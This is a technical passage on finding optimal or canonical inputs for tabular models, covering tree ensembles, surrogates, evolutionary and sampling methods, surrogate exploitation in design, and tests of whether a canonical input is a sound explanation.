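The optimal images they show have no recognisable pattern. Gradient searches produce noise-like images, and this result means that a better optimiser would not necessarily make them look like digits. The evidence comes from one very small network and a search without a prior, so it doesn't show how often optimal images lack a recognisable pattern in larger networks.

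Solving time rises quickly with the size of the network. In a related task, finding the smallest change that makes the network misclassify a digit, the solver took an average of 0.6 seconds on the same network. On a network with 70 hidden units in five layers, it finished only 67% of the searches within five minutes. Networks with up to 186 hidden units took an hour or more. Fischetti and Jo suggest finding a good input by gradient search first and then improving it with the solver.

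### Smoothing the trees

A smoothed copy of the ensemble has gradients. Lucic and Haned (2019), in *FOCUS*, replace each yes-or-no test with a sigmoid, a curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1. The test "age above 40" becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−σ(age − 40))),

where σ controls how steep the curve is. The smoothed value of a leaf is its original value multiplied by the sigmoids on the path to it.

For the three-tree model with σ = 0.2, the smoothed score at (35, 40) is 1.53 instead of 1. Its gradient is about 0.04 for both age and hours, so gradient ascent can move towards the box. With σ = 2, the smoothed score is almost exactly 1, but the gradient is only about 0.0001. A steeper curve therefore matches the ensemble more closely but gives the search a smaller gradient to follow.

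Smoothing also creates preferences the original model doesn't have. The original gives every row in the box the same score, but the smoothed score is highest at age 50 and keeps rising with hours. Smoothing can also hide a narrow box. Suppose a tree gives 3 for ages between 40 and 41, 2 for ages above 60 and 0 otherwise. With σ = 0.2, the narrow peak shrinks to about 0.8, so the highest smoothed scores are at ages well above 60.

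FOCUS finds counterfactual explanations using gradients from the smoothed copy, but checks every candidate on the original ensemble. It pushes the input towards a different prediction until the original ensemble's prediction changes. Lucic and Haned tested it on decision trees, random forests and another type of tree ensemble, after removing all categorical columns. They chose settings that gave a valid counterfactual for every test row, which was possible in all 42 experiments.

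An integer-programming method run for comparison could handle only 6 of the 12 models with a free version of its solver. Even for those 6, it found counterfactuals for only a small part of the test data.

The smoothed copies agreed with the original models on at least 70% of rows. That is high enough to guide a search, but too low to trust the copy's final score. The same procedure could find canonical inputs if the analyst maximised the smoothed score and then scored the final row with the original ensemble. Testing nearby rows on the original would also show how far the box extends.

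### Training a surrogate that has gradients

An analyst who can query a model but not inspect its internals can run it on many rows, train a neural network to predict its outputs, and then perform gradient ascent on the network's inputs.

The search then finds the surrogate network's preferred input, which may differ from the original model's. If the surrogate is trained only on rows with ages 20 to 59, its score rises at 40 and never falls. A search could therefore continue to age 80, where the three-tree model's score is no higher than at 35. Scoring the final row with the original model would reveal the error, and adding that row to the surrogate's training data would help correct it.

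*GIT-BO* (Yu, Picard and Ahmed, 2025) builds this correction into the search. Its surrogate is TabPFN v2, which predicts the output for a new row from a table of examples, without further training. At each step, the method computes the gradient of the predicted output at many rows and finds the ten directions in which that output varies most. It generates candidates along those directions and picks the one with the highest sum of predicted value and a bonus for uncertainty. It then evaluates that candidate on the real function and adds the result to the table.

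Yu and colleagues tested the method on 60 engineering and mathematical problems with up to 500 columns, and it ranked highest among the methods compared. These problems stand in for functions that are slow to evaluate. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) uses TabPFN in a similar role in evolutionary search. A random forest usually takes only milliseconds to query, so searching it directly is often simpler than maintaining a surrogate.

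### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate rows, makes random changes to them, and retains the highest-scoring ones. It needs only the model's outputs, and a random change can jump over a flat area that stops a gradient search.

The size of the changes matters. From (35, 40) in the three-tree model, a normally distributed change in age with a standard deviation of 10 years has a 30% chance of moving age to between 40 and 60. With a standard deviation of 1 year, the chance is about 1 in 3.5 million. Small changes can still accumulate, but the search gets no guidance until one of them crosses a threshold. The best row found may also not be the best that exists.

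Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI*, combine evolutionary search with a generator. As in the search of Nguyen and colleagues, they change a code z that the generator G turns into an input. If C is the classifier and y the desired vector of class probabilities, they minimise

Σⱼ (C(G(z))ⱼ − yⱼ)².

1. Draw 50 codes, with every number in each code between −5 and 5.
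2. Turn each code into an input, run the classifier, and keep the ten codes whose outputs are closest to the target.
3. Make two changed copies of each surviving code by adding random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.5. If an earlier change produced the surviving code, blend the new change with it, giving the earlier one a weight of 0.3.
4. Compare the copies with the originals and keep the best ten again.
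5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until even the worst candidate is close enough to the target.

The blending in step 3 is called momentum. The search keeps a code only if it scores well, so the change that produced it was probably in a useful direction.

### A random forest on the Adult data

Barbalau and colleagues tested the method on a random forest that predicts high or low income from the 14 columns of the Adult data set. They trained the forest on half of the training set, and it correctly classified 85.1% of the test rows. They trained the generator, a variational autoencoder with a code of only four numbers, on the other half. The search therefore did not need the forest's own training rows, but it did rely on similar rows from the same source.

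They published two exemplars, their term for canonical inputs, for each class. These are the most relevant columns.

| | Low income | Low income | High income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 28 | 19 | 48 | 38 |
| Education | 5th–6th grade | Some college | Doctorate | Professional school |
| Education number | 0 | 10 | 19 | 15 |
| Marital status | Never married | Never married | Married | Married |
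| Relationship | Other relative | Own child | Husband | Husband |
| Hours per week | 19 | 24 | 64 | 84 |
| Sex | Male | Female | Male | Male |
| Native country | Mexico | United States | United States | United States |

Barbalau and colleagues conclude that age, education and working hours influence the forest most. The high-income exemplars are older and highly educated, and work more than 40 hours a week. The low-income ones are mostly young people with little education and part-time jobs, although the search also produced some who were very old, retired and widowed.

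Two of the four rows are impossible. In the Adult data, the education number encodes the education column and runs from 1 for preschool to 16 for a doctorate, so 0 and 19 are out of range. They should be 3 for 5th–6th grade and 16 for a doctorate. The other two rows have the correct numbers.

This error was possible because the generator produces education and the education number through separate outputs, with nothing to keep them consistent. The search did not correct it because the forest's output is flat within each box. A standard random forest places its thresholds between values that occur in the training data, so no threshold for the education number can be higher than 15.5. Every tree therefore treats 19 like 16, and replacing one with the other would not change the forest's output. Replacing 0 with 3 might change the output, because there could be thresholds between 1 and 3.

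### Whether the bias came from the forest or the generator

Barbalau and colleagues also report a possible bias in the forest, which they suggest tends to classify Mexicans as having low incomes. All their high-income exemplars were men born in the United States, and they describe the low-income exemplars as people born in Mexico. However, one of the two low-income rows they published describes a woman born in the United States.

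The exemplars alone can't show whether the forest uses native country or sex. The generator learned which values tend to occur together, and it sets all 14 columns from only four numbers. If people in the data with little schooling are more often from Mexico, a search for little schooling could also produce "Mexico", even if the forest ignores country. Similarly, the generator will usually pair "husband" with "male", whether or not the forest uses sex.

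A direct test would take many real rows, change only the native country from Mexico to the United States, and compare the forest's predicted probabilities. Any difference would come from the forest, because the test doesn't use the generator. Sex is harder to test on married people, because changing "male" to "female" but leaving "husband" makes the row contradictory, and changing both columns would mix their effects. Unmarried people would be better for that test.

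The test could also find a bias the forest learned from its training data. Such a bias would still matter to anyone affected by the model's decisions, but it is a different finding from a correlation that exists only in the generator.

### How fast evolutionary search is

The same paper compares evolutionary and gradient search, but on a neural network that recognises facial expressions in photographs. Each method made 1,000 attempts to generate a face that the network classified with more than 95% confidence.

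| Method, tested on face images | Successful attempts | Average calls to the classifier | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 955 | 378 | 3.77 s |
| Evolutionary search | 1,000 | 323 | 0.14 s |
| Evolutionary search with momentum | 1,000 | 263 | 0.12 s |

The evolutionary search was about 31 times as fast, partly because it could evaluate many images at once and did not have to back-propagate through the classifier and generator. These figures are weak evidence about tabular data. The same comparison would be impossible for the Adult forest because it has no useful gradients.

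The objective may also have put the gradient method at a disadvantage. Barbalau and colleagues noticed in early trials that the gradient fell from around 0.1 to around 10⁻⁸ within five steps. As described earlier, the gradient of the squared error on a probability vanishes when the softmax saturates. Maximising a logit or a log probability might have made the gradient search more reliable.

### Sampling from predicted probabilities

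Sampling can show the extent of a box instead of picking one row from it. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm works like the Langevin sampler described earlier but proposes new rows without a gradient, so it needs only the model's predicted probability p(y | x) and a prior π(x). It accepts a move from row x to row x′ with probability

a = min{1, [p(y | x′) π(x′)] / [p(y | x) π(x)]}.

This formula assumes that the algorithm is as likely to propose a move from x to x′ as the reverse.

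Suppose the three-tree model turns its score into a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(2 − score)), which gives 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73 for scores of 1, 2 and 3. Let the prior be uniform over ages 20 to 80 and working weeks of 20 to 70 hours. The sampler accepts every permitted move within a box, so its samples spread evenly across that box. But only 26% of samples fall in the preferred box, because the model's predicted probabilities in the other boxes are not much lower. Raising the predicted probabilities to the tenth power, equivalent to a temperature of 0.1, increases this share to 94%.

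Neighbouring samples are usually similar, so the method may need many calls to the model before the samples match the distribution defined by the model and the prior.

In *Data reconstruction from machine learning models via inverse estimation and Bayesian inference*, Hartoyo, Ciupek and colleagues used this algorithm to reconstruct a model's training data. They tested it on neural networks, gradient-boosted trees and decision trees, with data that included heart disease records and small molecules. The reconstructed distributions were closer to the real ones when the model or the assumed prior was more accurate. New models trained on the reconstructed data performed about as well as the originals on the same test sets.

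The samples depend on the prior because, under Bayes' rule, the classifier supplies only p(y | x). With an accurate prior, the samples can look like real members of the class even if the model has stored none of its training rows.

The choice between these methods depends on how much of the model the analyst can see and how strong a guarantee they need.

| Method | What it needs | Guarantee | Main cost |
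|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | The trees or network weights | A proven optimum, or a known gap if stopped early | May take too long on large models |
| Smoothed trees | The trees | None for the original ensemble | Can hide narrow boxes |
| Surrogate | Outputs for many rows | None | Must be accurate wherever the search goes |
| Evolutionary search | Outputs | None within a fixed number of calls | Depends on the size of the random changes |
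| Metropolis–Hastings sampling | Predicted probabilities and a prior | The correct distribution in the long run | Many calls, and no sure sign that the run was long enough |

An analyst with access to the trees could also combine methods, using evolutionary search to find a high-scoring row and then an integer-programming solver to calculate an upper bound on the score. If the row's score is within 1% of the bound, further searching can raise it only slightly.

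### How much the restriction matters in 2026

Gradient-boosted trees were the default for tabular prediction for many years, so methods that required a gradient often excluded the most accurate model. Tabular foundation models have changed this. They are large neural networks, often pretrained on synthetic tables. To make a prediction, a tabular foundation model takes as input a new row and a context table of labelled rows, and its weights do not change.

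*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, describes foundation models as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks. The top ten methods on TabArena, which has 51 data sets, are all either foundation models or highly optimised systems that choose and tune models automatically.

Standard benchmarks usually split rows at random into training and test sets. *Beyond IID* (2026), whose authors include Prior Labs staff, introduced BeyondArena, a more varied benchmark of 142 data sets. Some of its tasks are grouped, meaning the test rows come from groups absent from the training data, such as a different hospital. Open foundation models were competitive with or better than conventional tree-based and deep-learning models on data sets with up to 100,000 rows, but the conventional models still did better on grouped or larger data.

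TabPFN-3.5 came out three months later and ranked first on BeyondArena overall. Tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks still led on grouped, temporal and large data, although TabPFN-3.5 matched the best alternatives on grouped and temporal tables of up to 100,000 rows. Ordinary neural networks also have input gradients, so an analyst who can choose the model often no longer has to give up accuracy to get them.

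Many analysts don't have that choice. If a bank already uses boosted trees, the canonical input of a foundation model with the bank's data as context would describe the foundation model, not the trees. Some organisations may also distil a foundation model into boosted trees before using it. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) presents a way to do this, producing trees that run on ordinary processors. The deployed model would then have no useful gradient either.

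### Gradients in a tabular foundation model

Yu and colleagues back-propagate from TabPFN v2's prediction to the new row, which shows that the gradient is available in practice. Analysts can also run many searches at once. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that new rows in TabPFN draw on the context rows but not on one another, so a thousand starting rows can share a batch without affecting each other's results.

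The gradient may still be incomplete. TabPFN-3.5 receives each number both as a standardised value and as a rank among the context rows in the same column. If the context contains incomes of 40,000 and 50,000 with none in between, an applicant's rank is the same at 41,000 and 49,000, then jumps at 50,000. Back-propagation through the standardised value works normally, but the derivative of the rank is zero between context values, so the gradient leaves out any effect that income has through its rank. An analyst can check for this by moving the input's value in that column past several context values and running the model again, or by finishing with a gradient-free search.

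### A canonical input that depends on the context table

An ordinary classifier stores what it has learned in its weights. A tabular foundation model gets its classes and examples from the context table D, so its prediction has the form q(y | x, D), in the notation of *VIP-COP* (2026). The same weights can predict loan repayment with one table and heart disease with another. There is no canonical input for the weights alone, only for the weights and a particular table:

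x*(D) = argmaxₓ [log q(y | x, D) − penalty(x)].

A simple voting model shows how much the table can matter. Each context row votes for its own class with a weight of exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2), where x is the new applicant's standardised income and xᵢ is that row's income. If the context contains one refused applicant with an income of 0 and one approved applicant with an income of 2, the logit gap for approval is 2x − 2, so the canonical income is the highest value the search allows.

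If we add one more refused applicant, with an income of 4, the probability of approval peaks at 0.79 at an income of 2 and falls towards zero as income rises further. The new row moves the canonical income from the upper limit to 2 without changing the model's weights.

Real foundation models are more complicated, but they may make some of their predictions in a similar way. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) approximates TabPFN v2 as a weighted vote of the context rows, and TabICLv2 as a rule that picks the class with the nearest prototype. These approximations matched the models' own predictions about as closely with 1,000 context rows as with 1,500.

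A foundation model's canonical input can change between two predictions if the data in its context changes, whereas an ordinary classifier must be retrained on new data first. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) points out that the effective decision rule can vary with the context even for the same person. A bank that adds last month's applicants to the context may therefore need to find a new canonical input each month.

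Some users also shorten the context to save time or improve accuracy. *VIP-COP* searches for a useful subset of the context's rows and columns, and *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) notes that performance depends heavily on the number of context rows. An analyst should therefore use the same context as the deployed system and report it with the result. Repeating the search with several random subsets of the context would show which features of the canonical input depend on a few rows.

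Data attribution could then identify those rows. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and Dugelay, 2026) estimates how much each context row influences a prediction, using linear models trained on the foundation model's internal representations. The method needs only one run of the foundation model and has been tested for finding wrongly labelled rows, among other uses. In the voting example, such a method should pick out the refused applicant with an income of 4. If that label were wrong, the bank could correct it in the context and repeat the search without retraining.

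## Using the optimised input as a design

An optimised row can also serve as a design for something to build. If a model predicts the strength of an alloy from its recipe, an engineer can search for the recipe with the highest predicted strength and then make it. The search method is the same, but errors in the model have different consequences. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that any alloy with a lot of copper will be strong. A copper-rich canonical input is then a useful finding for someone studying what the model has learned, but an engineer who follows that recipe will make a weak alloy.

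In design work, the model is a surrogate for a real process or a slow simulation, and only the real process can show whether a design works. According to *Inverse Design*, a tutorial for the athena neural-network library, the search solves the problem for the trained network and not necessarily for the original function. The tutorial's last step, "verify", runs the same network on the optimised input, which confirms that the search reached its target but can't reveal an error in the network.

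### How the search exploits a surrogate

Suppose a farm's yield depends on its fertiliser dose x as f(x) = 6x − x², so the best dose is 3, with a yield of 9. The farm has only ever used doses between 0 and 2. A small ReLU network trained on its records has learned

f̂(x) = 5 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1).

Between 0 and 2, the network's error never exceeds 0.25. The spreader can deliver doses of up to 6.

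| Dose | Predicted yield | True yield | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The network's slope remains 3 at a dose of 2 and beyond, so gradient ascent passes the best dose without slowing down and stops at 6, where the network overestimates the yield most. This is called surrogate exploitation; *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field by Kim, Gu and Yuan (2025), calls it objective hacking.

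A milder form of the problem occurs even within the range of the data. Suppose 100 designs are equally good and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The design with the highest prediction is the one with the largest upward error, which is about 2.5 on average. Searching more designs increases the expected size of this error.

A low average error is therefore not enough. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier proofs of this. In one example, a model can learn any function in a family of convex functions with values between 0 and 1 accurately on average from a manageable number of samples. Yet no method can use such samples to guarantee finding a point where the function's value is much less than 0.5 above its minimum. The samples reveal the function's value almost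 everywhere, but not the few details that determine where the minimum lies.

Qian and colleagues also prove that accuracy along the path of the search can be enough. Suppose the true function is convex and the surrogate's gradient is within ζ of the true gradient at every point the search visits. After T steps of projected gradient descent, the average of the visited points has a value within

(G + ζ)D / √T + ζD

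of the minimum. Here G is the largest possible length of the true gradient and D is the width of the permitted region. With G = D = 1, ζ = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.111. Further steps can remove the 0.011 but not the 0.1 that comes from the surrogate. The same bound applies to maximising the farm's yield, but there the gradient error reaches 9 at a dose of 6, where the network's slope is 3 and the true slope is −6. In practice, nobody can check this condition from past data alone, because the true gradients are unknown.

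### Recommending settings for a yeast simulation

*NNVA* uses one network both to explain a simulation and to find better settings for it. The simulation models how the protein Cdc42 gathers on one side of a yeast cell during mating. It has 35 input parameters with unknown values and outputs the protein's concentration at 400 points around the cell membrane. One run takes 2.3 hours on a supercomputing cluster, while the network predicts the result in a quarter of a second.

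The researchers trained the network on 3,000 runs with random parameter values. Few of these runs produced strong polarisation, meaning a high concentration in one small region, so they gave those runs extra weight. To recommend settings, the system maximises

fᵢ(x) − λ‖x − x′‖²,

where fᵢ is the predicted concentration at point i and x′ is a known setting that anchors the search. Users can also ask for high concentrations at the top of the cell and low ones everywhere else, which is the pattern of a polarised cell.

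This approach produced seven new settings, some of which may include further manual adjustments. The researchers found another eight by changing the parameters the prediction was most sensitive to. They then ran the original simulation on all 15 and scored the polarisation from 0 to 1.

| Source | Polarisation score |
|---|---|
| All 15 new settings | Above 0.5 |
| Best five of the 15 | Above 0.8 |
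| Best setting, from the optimiser | 0.82 |
| Two settings from an earlier polynomial surrogate | 0.57 and 0.64 |
| Microscope image of a real, highly polarised cell | 0.87 |

None of the random training runs had scored close to 0.8, so the search found settings better than any in the training data, and the simulation confirmed them. The test doesn't show that yeast cells have these parameter values, because quite different settings can produce similar polarisation.

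The same study also used the network to explain how the parameters affect polarisation. In one configuration, the prediction was most sensitive to the rates at which Cdc42 activates and deactivates, which had opposite effects, as expected from the biology. The network's 15 most influential parameters for strong polarisation were in almost the same order as in an earlier analysis by the biologists.

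### Aiming for a target with the neural adjoint

Engineers often want a particular output instead of the highest one. In *Benchmarking Deep Inverse Models over time, and the Neural-Adjoint method*, Ren, Padilla and Malof (2020) train a network to imitate a simulator, then use gradient descent on the input to bring the network's prediction close to the target. They start from a thousand random inputs, rank the results by the network's predicted error, and run the best few through the simulator.

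Many of these searches ended outside the training data, where the network was badly wrong. Ren and colleagues therefore added a boundary penalty for each column:

max(0, |x − μ| − R/2).

Here μ is the column's mean in the training data and R is its range. For the farm, with μ = 1 and R = 2, the penalty is zero for doses from 0 to 2 and rises by 1 for each unit above 2. Since the predicted yield rises by 3 per unit, the penalty needs a weight above 3 to stop the ascent. The search then ends at a dose of 2, with a true yield of 8. This matches the best yield in the farm's records, but the penalty also rules out the better dose of 3.

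Ren and colleagues compared the method with five others that learn to produce inputs directly from a target. The table gives the mean squared error of the best of 200 attempts per target.

| Task | Inputs | Outputs | Neural adjoint | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistics | 4 | 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sine wave | 2 | 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Robotic arm | 4 | 2 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
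| Metamaterial | 8 | 300 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

Without the boundary penalty, the error on the ballistics task was 1.39, more than five million times the error with it. On the robotic arm it was only about nine times as large. How much the penalty helps depends on what the network predicts outside the data, which can change when the same network is retrained. Ren and colleagues fitted a small network to a sine wave twice. The first time, its predictions outside the data were close to zero and caused little trouble. The second time, they followed sloping lines, and some searches ended on those lines, where the predictions were within 0.1 of the target but the true error was 0.7. Adding the penalty reduced the true error to 0.004.

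The metamaterial task is to choose the sizes of four tiny cylinders so that they reflect light in a desired way. The physics simulation was too slow for a shared benchmark, so Ren and colleagues replaced it with an ensemble of networks trained on about 40,000 simulated examples. The ensemble's own mean squared error was 6 × 10⁻⁵, nearly as large as the neural adjoint's error in the table, so the designs could be noticeably less accurate in the physics simulation.

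Separate limits for each column also ignore combinations of columns. The bank's applicant with a very high income in a very cheap town could be within both limits. Limits work better when the researchers chose the training inputs themselves. Borse, Gulakala and Stoffel (2024), in *Developement of Reinforcement Learning based Optimisation Method for Side-Sill Design*, include network inversion with limits on each input among their methods for designing a car's side sill, a beam that absorbs energy in a crash. Their table lists seven wall thicknesses and the results for each of 310 simulated crashes. They drew each thickness at random within its range, so no type of combination is systematically missing. Coverage is still sparse, because dividing each range into "thin" and "thick" gives 128 combinations, with an average of 2.4 crashes each.

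### Comparing predicted and computed properties of molecules

In chemistry, researchers can check a design by calculating its properties from quantum mechanics. In *Using GNN property predictors as molecule generators*, Therrien, Sargent and Voznyy (2024) trained a network to predict a molecule's energy gap, which affects the colour of light it can emit. They then fixed the weights and used gradients to change the molecule's atoms and bonds. Their representation enforces the rules for how many bonds each atom can form, so the search returns valid molecules. They also penalised straying from the average composition of the training data.

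The search generated 100 molecules for each of three target gaps. For each molecule, it stopped only when the predicted gap was within 0.01 electronvolts (eV) of the target, so every molecule met its target according to the network. The next table shows the gaps from the quantum-mechanical calculation.

| Target gap | Designs within 0.5 eV of target | Average error of designs | Training molecules within 0.5 eV |
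|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 eV | 46% | 0.81 eV | 3.4% |
| 6.8 eV | 50% | 0.83 eV | 24% |
| 9.3 eV | 34% | 0.83 eV | 6.0% |

On ordinary test molecules, the network's average error was 0.12 eV, about one seventh of its error on the designs. The search was still far better than picking known molecules at random. A genetic algorithm using the same network did about as well, with 36, 46 and 37 molecules within 0.5 eV, so the difficulty is not specific to gradient-based search.

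Many of the worst errors involved molecules with a bond between two oxygen atoms. For one group of them, the network predicted gaps of about 9.3 eV, while the computed gaps were about 8 eV. Those designs failed because the network overestimates the gap for these molecules. Therrien and colleagues suggest retraining the network on more molecules with this bond.

### Ensembles and pessimistic surrogates

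An ensemble is a group of surrogates trained separately. The search can maximise their average prediction or, more cautiously, their lowest one. This helps where the members disagree, but they may all be wrong in the same way. Suppose the farm trains a second network that learns 4.5 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1.5), which is also accurate to within 0.6 for doses between 0 and 2. At a dose of 6, it predicts a yield of 18 and the first network predicts 20. Maximising the lower of the two predictions still selects a dose of 6, where the true yield is zero.

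Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, change the training so that the surrogate becomes pessimistic about the designs a search would find. During training, they repeatedly start from known designs and take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate. The training loss is

½ · mean squared error on the data + α (mean prediction after ascent − mean prediction on the data).

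The second term lowers predictions for the designs that ascent reaches and raises them for known designs. To see the effect, imagine a model that can set its prediction for each design freely. If known designs have density p at some point, ascended designs have density m, and the true value is y, then the prediction that minimises the loss is

y + α(1 − m/p).

The prediction is α too low where designs produced by gradient ascent are twice as common as known designs, and α/2 too high where they are half as common. This makes the model less accurate but keeps the search near the data. Where there are no known designs, only the network's smoothness limits how far the prediction can fall, so Trabucco and colleagues adjust α automatically to keep the gap between the average predictions for the two groups near a set value.

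The final search starts from the best known design and also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions. Under several assumptions, including a large enough α, the average prediction for the ascended designs is provably no higher than their average true value, although the model can still overestimate a single design.

On seven design tasks, their method had a normalised average score of 0.985, and the next best, an ensemble average, had 0.852. In 2026, Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on Design-Bench, a benchmark of this kind. The next table shows three of its tasks, in which the designs are rows of numbers. Each method proposes 128 designs, the benchmark evaluates them, and the method's score is that of its best design. A score of 0 corresponds to the worst design in the benchmark's full data and 1 to the best. Part of that data is hidden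 from the methods.

| Method | Ant robot (60 columns) | D'Kitty robot (56 columns) | Superconductor (86 columns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the available data | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 |
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 |
| Ensemble, average prediction | 0.306 | 0.875 | 0.508 |
| Ensemble, lowest prediction | 0.282 | 0.884 | 0.514 |
| Conservative objective model | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 |
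| Qian and colleagues' method | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 |

On the Ant robot, even the best of plain ascent's 128 designs scored about half as much as a design already in the data, and ensembles hardly helped. The conservative model avoided this failure, but on superconductors it did worse than plain ascent, perhaps because it was too conservative. The superconductor scores are also less meaningful than the others because, in the version Trabucco and colleagues used, they come from a random forest. A high score therefore means that two models predict a good superconductor, without a measurement to confirm it.

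Qian and colleagues' own method had the best average rank across five tasks, 3.1 out of 25. It builds paths through known designs, moving from each one to a nearby design with a similar or better score. It favours moves along the gradient of an ensemble, but less strongly where the members disagree. A diffusion model then learns these paths and extends them to new designs. Finally, the method groups the best candidates into 128 clusters and takes one from each, so that a single error in the surrogate is less likely to spoil the whole batch.

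These scores are for the best of 128 designs. An engineer who can afford to build only one should expect a worse result.

### Testing designs and retraining the surrogate

A test of an optimised design has to use something other than the surrogate that guided the search. *Differentiable inverse design of short-range order in high-entropy alloys* (2026) describes a search that adjusts the arrangement of atoms in an alloy for 1,500 steps, in about 0.8 seconds. A separate simulation then calculates the elastic properties of the final design. *Generative Inversion for Property-Targeted Materials Design* (2025) uses a table of 750 alloys, with columns for composition and processing. It searches through a generator, which keeps designs closer to known alloys, and also proposes validating the final recipe by detailed simulation or in the laboratory.

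Adding the test results to the training data corrects the surrogate where the search went wrong. In *Active Learning Enables Generation of Molecules that Advance the Known Pareto Front*, Antoniuk, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 10,206 known molecules. For density, the prediction error was 11 to 19 times as large on newly generated molecules as on known ones, and it was small only when the training data contained similar molecules. They then calculated the true properties of the new molecules, retrained the networks and repeated the process, which reduced the error on generated molecules by a factor of up to 19. The share of predicted top performers that really were top performers rose from 7% to 86%. Their generator was a genetic algorithm, but retraining works the same way with gradient ascent.

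The choice of designs to test also matters. In the first three rounds, Antoniuk and colleagues tested a random selection that included molecules with low predicted values, and found that this improved the networks more than testing only the top predictions. For example, on the farm, after a trial at a dose of 6 gives no yield, a model that joins the known points with straight lines has its peak at 2. The farm has already tried that dose, so testing only the top prediction would add no new information. A trial at 4 gives a yield of 8, the same as at 2, which suggests that the doses in between are worth trying.

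### When changing a column doesn't change the outcome

A design can fail even if the surrogate's predictions are perfectly accurate. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers are well organised. Of these, 90% repay their loans, compared with 60% of the others. The payment method does not affect repayment, but 80% of the organised borrowers use automatic payments, compared with 20% of the others. The bank's table records the payment method but not how organised people are.

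Among borrowers with automatic payments, 80% are organised, so the share who repay is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%. Among those without, it is 66%. An accurate classifier learns this difference, and its canonical input for "repays" uses automatic payments. But if the bank moves everyone to automatic payments, the overall repayment rate stays at 75%, because nobody has become better organised.

Limits, ensembles and pessimistic training can't prevent this mistake, because the row is realistic, the predictions are correct, and several models would make the same ones. Retraining on new records of the same kind would give the same result. The bank could detect the mistake by choosing at random which borrowers get automatic payments, since 75% of both groups would then repay.

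Adding a column for how organised people are would also solve the problem, because the payment method makes no difference within either group. But extra columns can hide real effects. Suppose a training course raises people's incomes, which makes them more likely to repay. A model with columns for both the course and income can give the course a gradient of zero, because the gradient measures the effect of changing the course while income stays the same.

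Tables from simulations largely avoid this problem. In the yeast and side-sill studies, the researchers set the inputs at random and ran the simulation, so no hidden factor could influence both the inputs and the result. Any difference in the output must therefore come from the inputs, at least within the simulation. Historical records may contain the effects of such hidden factors. In the heart-disease study by Lash and colleagues, for example, patients with better diets may also have been healthier for reasons missing from the records. Both the model behind the recommendations and the one used to check them would then overestimate the effect of changing diet.

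## Testing whether a canonical input is a sound explanation

An analyst who uses a canonical input as an explanation has to check separately whether the model gives the finished row the score obtained in the search, whether other searches lead to similar rows, whether such a row could exist, and whether a hypothesis drawn from it holds for other rows. No single test covers all of these, whereas an engineer can judge an optimised design by building it.

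The next table applies these checks to the bank's first loan network, which uses applicants' income, debt, years in their current job, missed payments and housing. The figures are invented. Held-out applicants are real people whose records the bank kept out of both the training data and the search.

| Question | A pass | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the finished row reach the target? | The logit gap is 8.3 during the search and 8.1 after rounding | The gap falls from 8.3 to 1.4 after rounding |
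| Does the result recur? | Missed payments end at 0 in 97 of 100 runs | Years in the job end anywhere from 0 to 40, like the starting values |
| Is the row plausible? | It obeys every rule, and 20% of held-out applicants lie farther from the training data | It obeys every rule, but no held-out applicant lies as far from the training data |
| Does a hypothesis drawn from it predict the scores of other rows? | Removing a missed payment raises the score of 94% of held-out applicants who have one | Adding five years in the job raises the score of only 6% of held-out applicants |

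### Scoring the finished row

After rounding, clipping and recomputing any totals, the analyst runs the row through the original model again. In the failed case, the search had ended with housing half "owns" and half "lives with family", and most of the score depended on this mixture. The rounded row would fail a target gap of at least 5, although its probability of "grant" is still 0.80.

A model can fail to assign a generated input to the intended class even when the search maximised that class's output. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, generated images for the classes of several image networks and then had each network classify the results. ResNet50 assigned the intended class to only 29% of the images from MACO, a leading activation-maximisation method, but to 99.9% of those from their own method. They attribute the failures to irrelevant features in the images.

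### Repeating the search

Repeating the optimisation from different starting rows shows which columns' final values depend on the model. If years in the job are as widely spread at the end of the runs as at the start, the 31 years in one canonical input are left over from its starting row. If the runs end in two tight clusters, that suggests two real optima, as in the earlier model for large and small loans.

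Changing the strength of the penalty helps separate findings about the model from the analyst's choices. In the two-column logistic model, for example, the preference for high income and low debt remains when the penalty changes, but the exact figure for the ideal income shifts.

Retraining is a stricter check. Suppose the bank trains ten networks on the same data from different random weights, and only three of them favour long employment. The preference is then a poor guide to what the data contain, but it still matters if the bank uses one of those three. The analyst should also score each network's canonical inputs on the other nine, because in Soomro and colleagues' work on speech, the second classifier rejected most inputs optimised for the first.

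### Comparing the row with real ones

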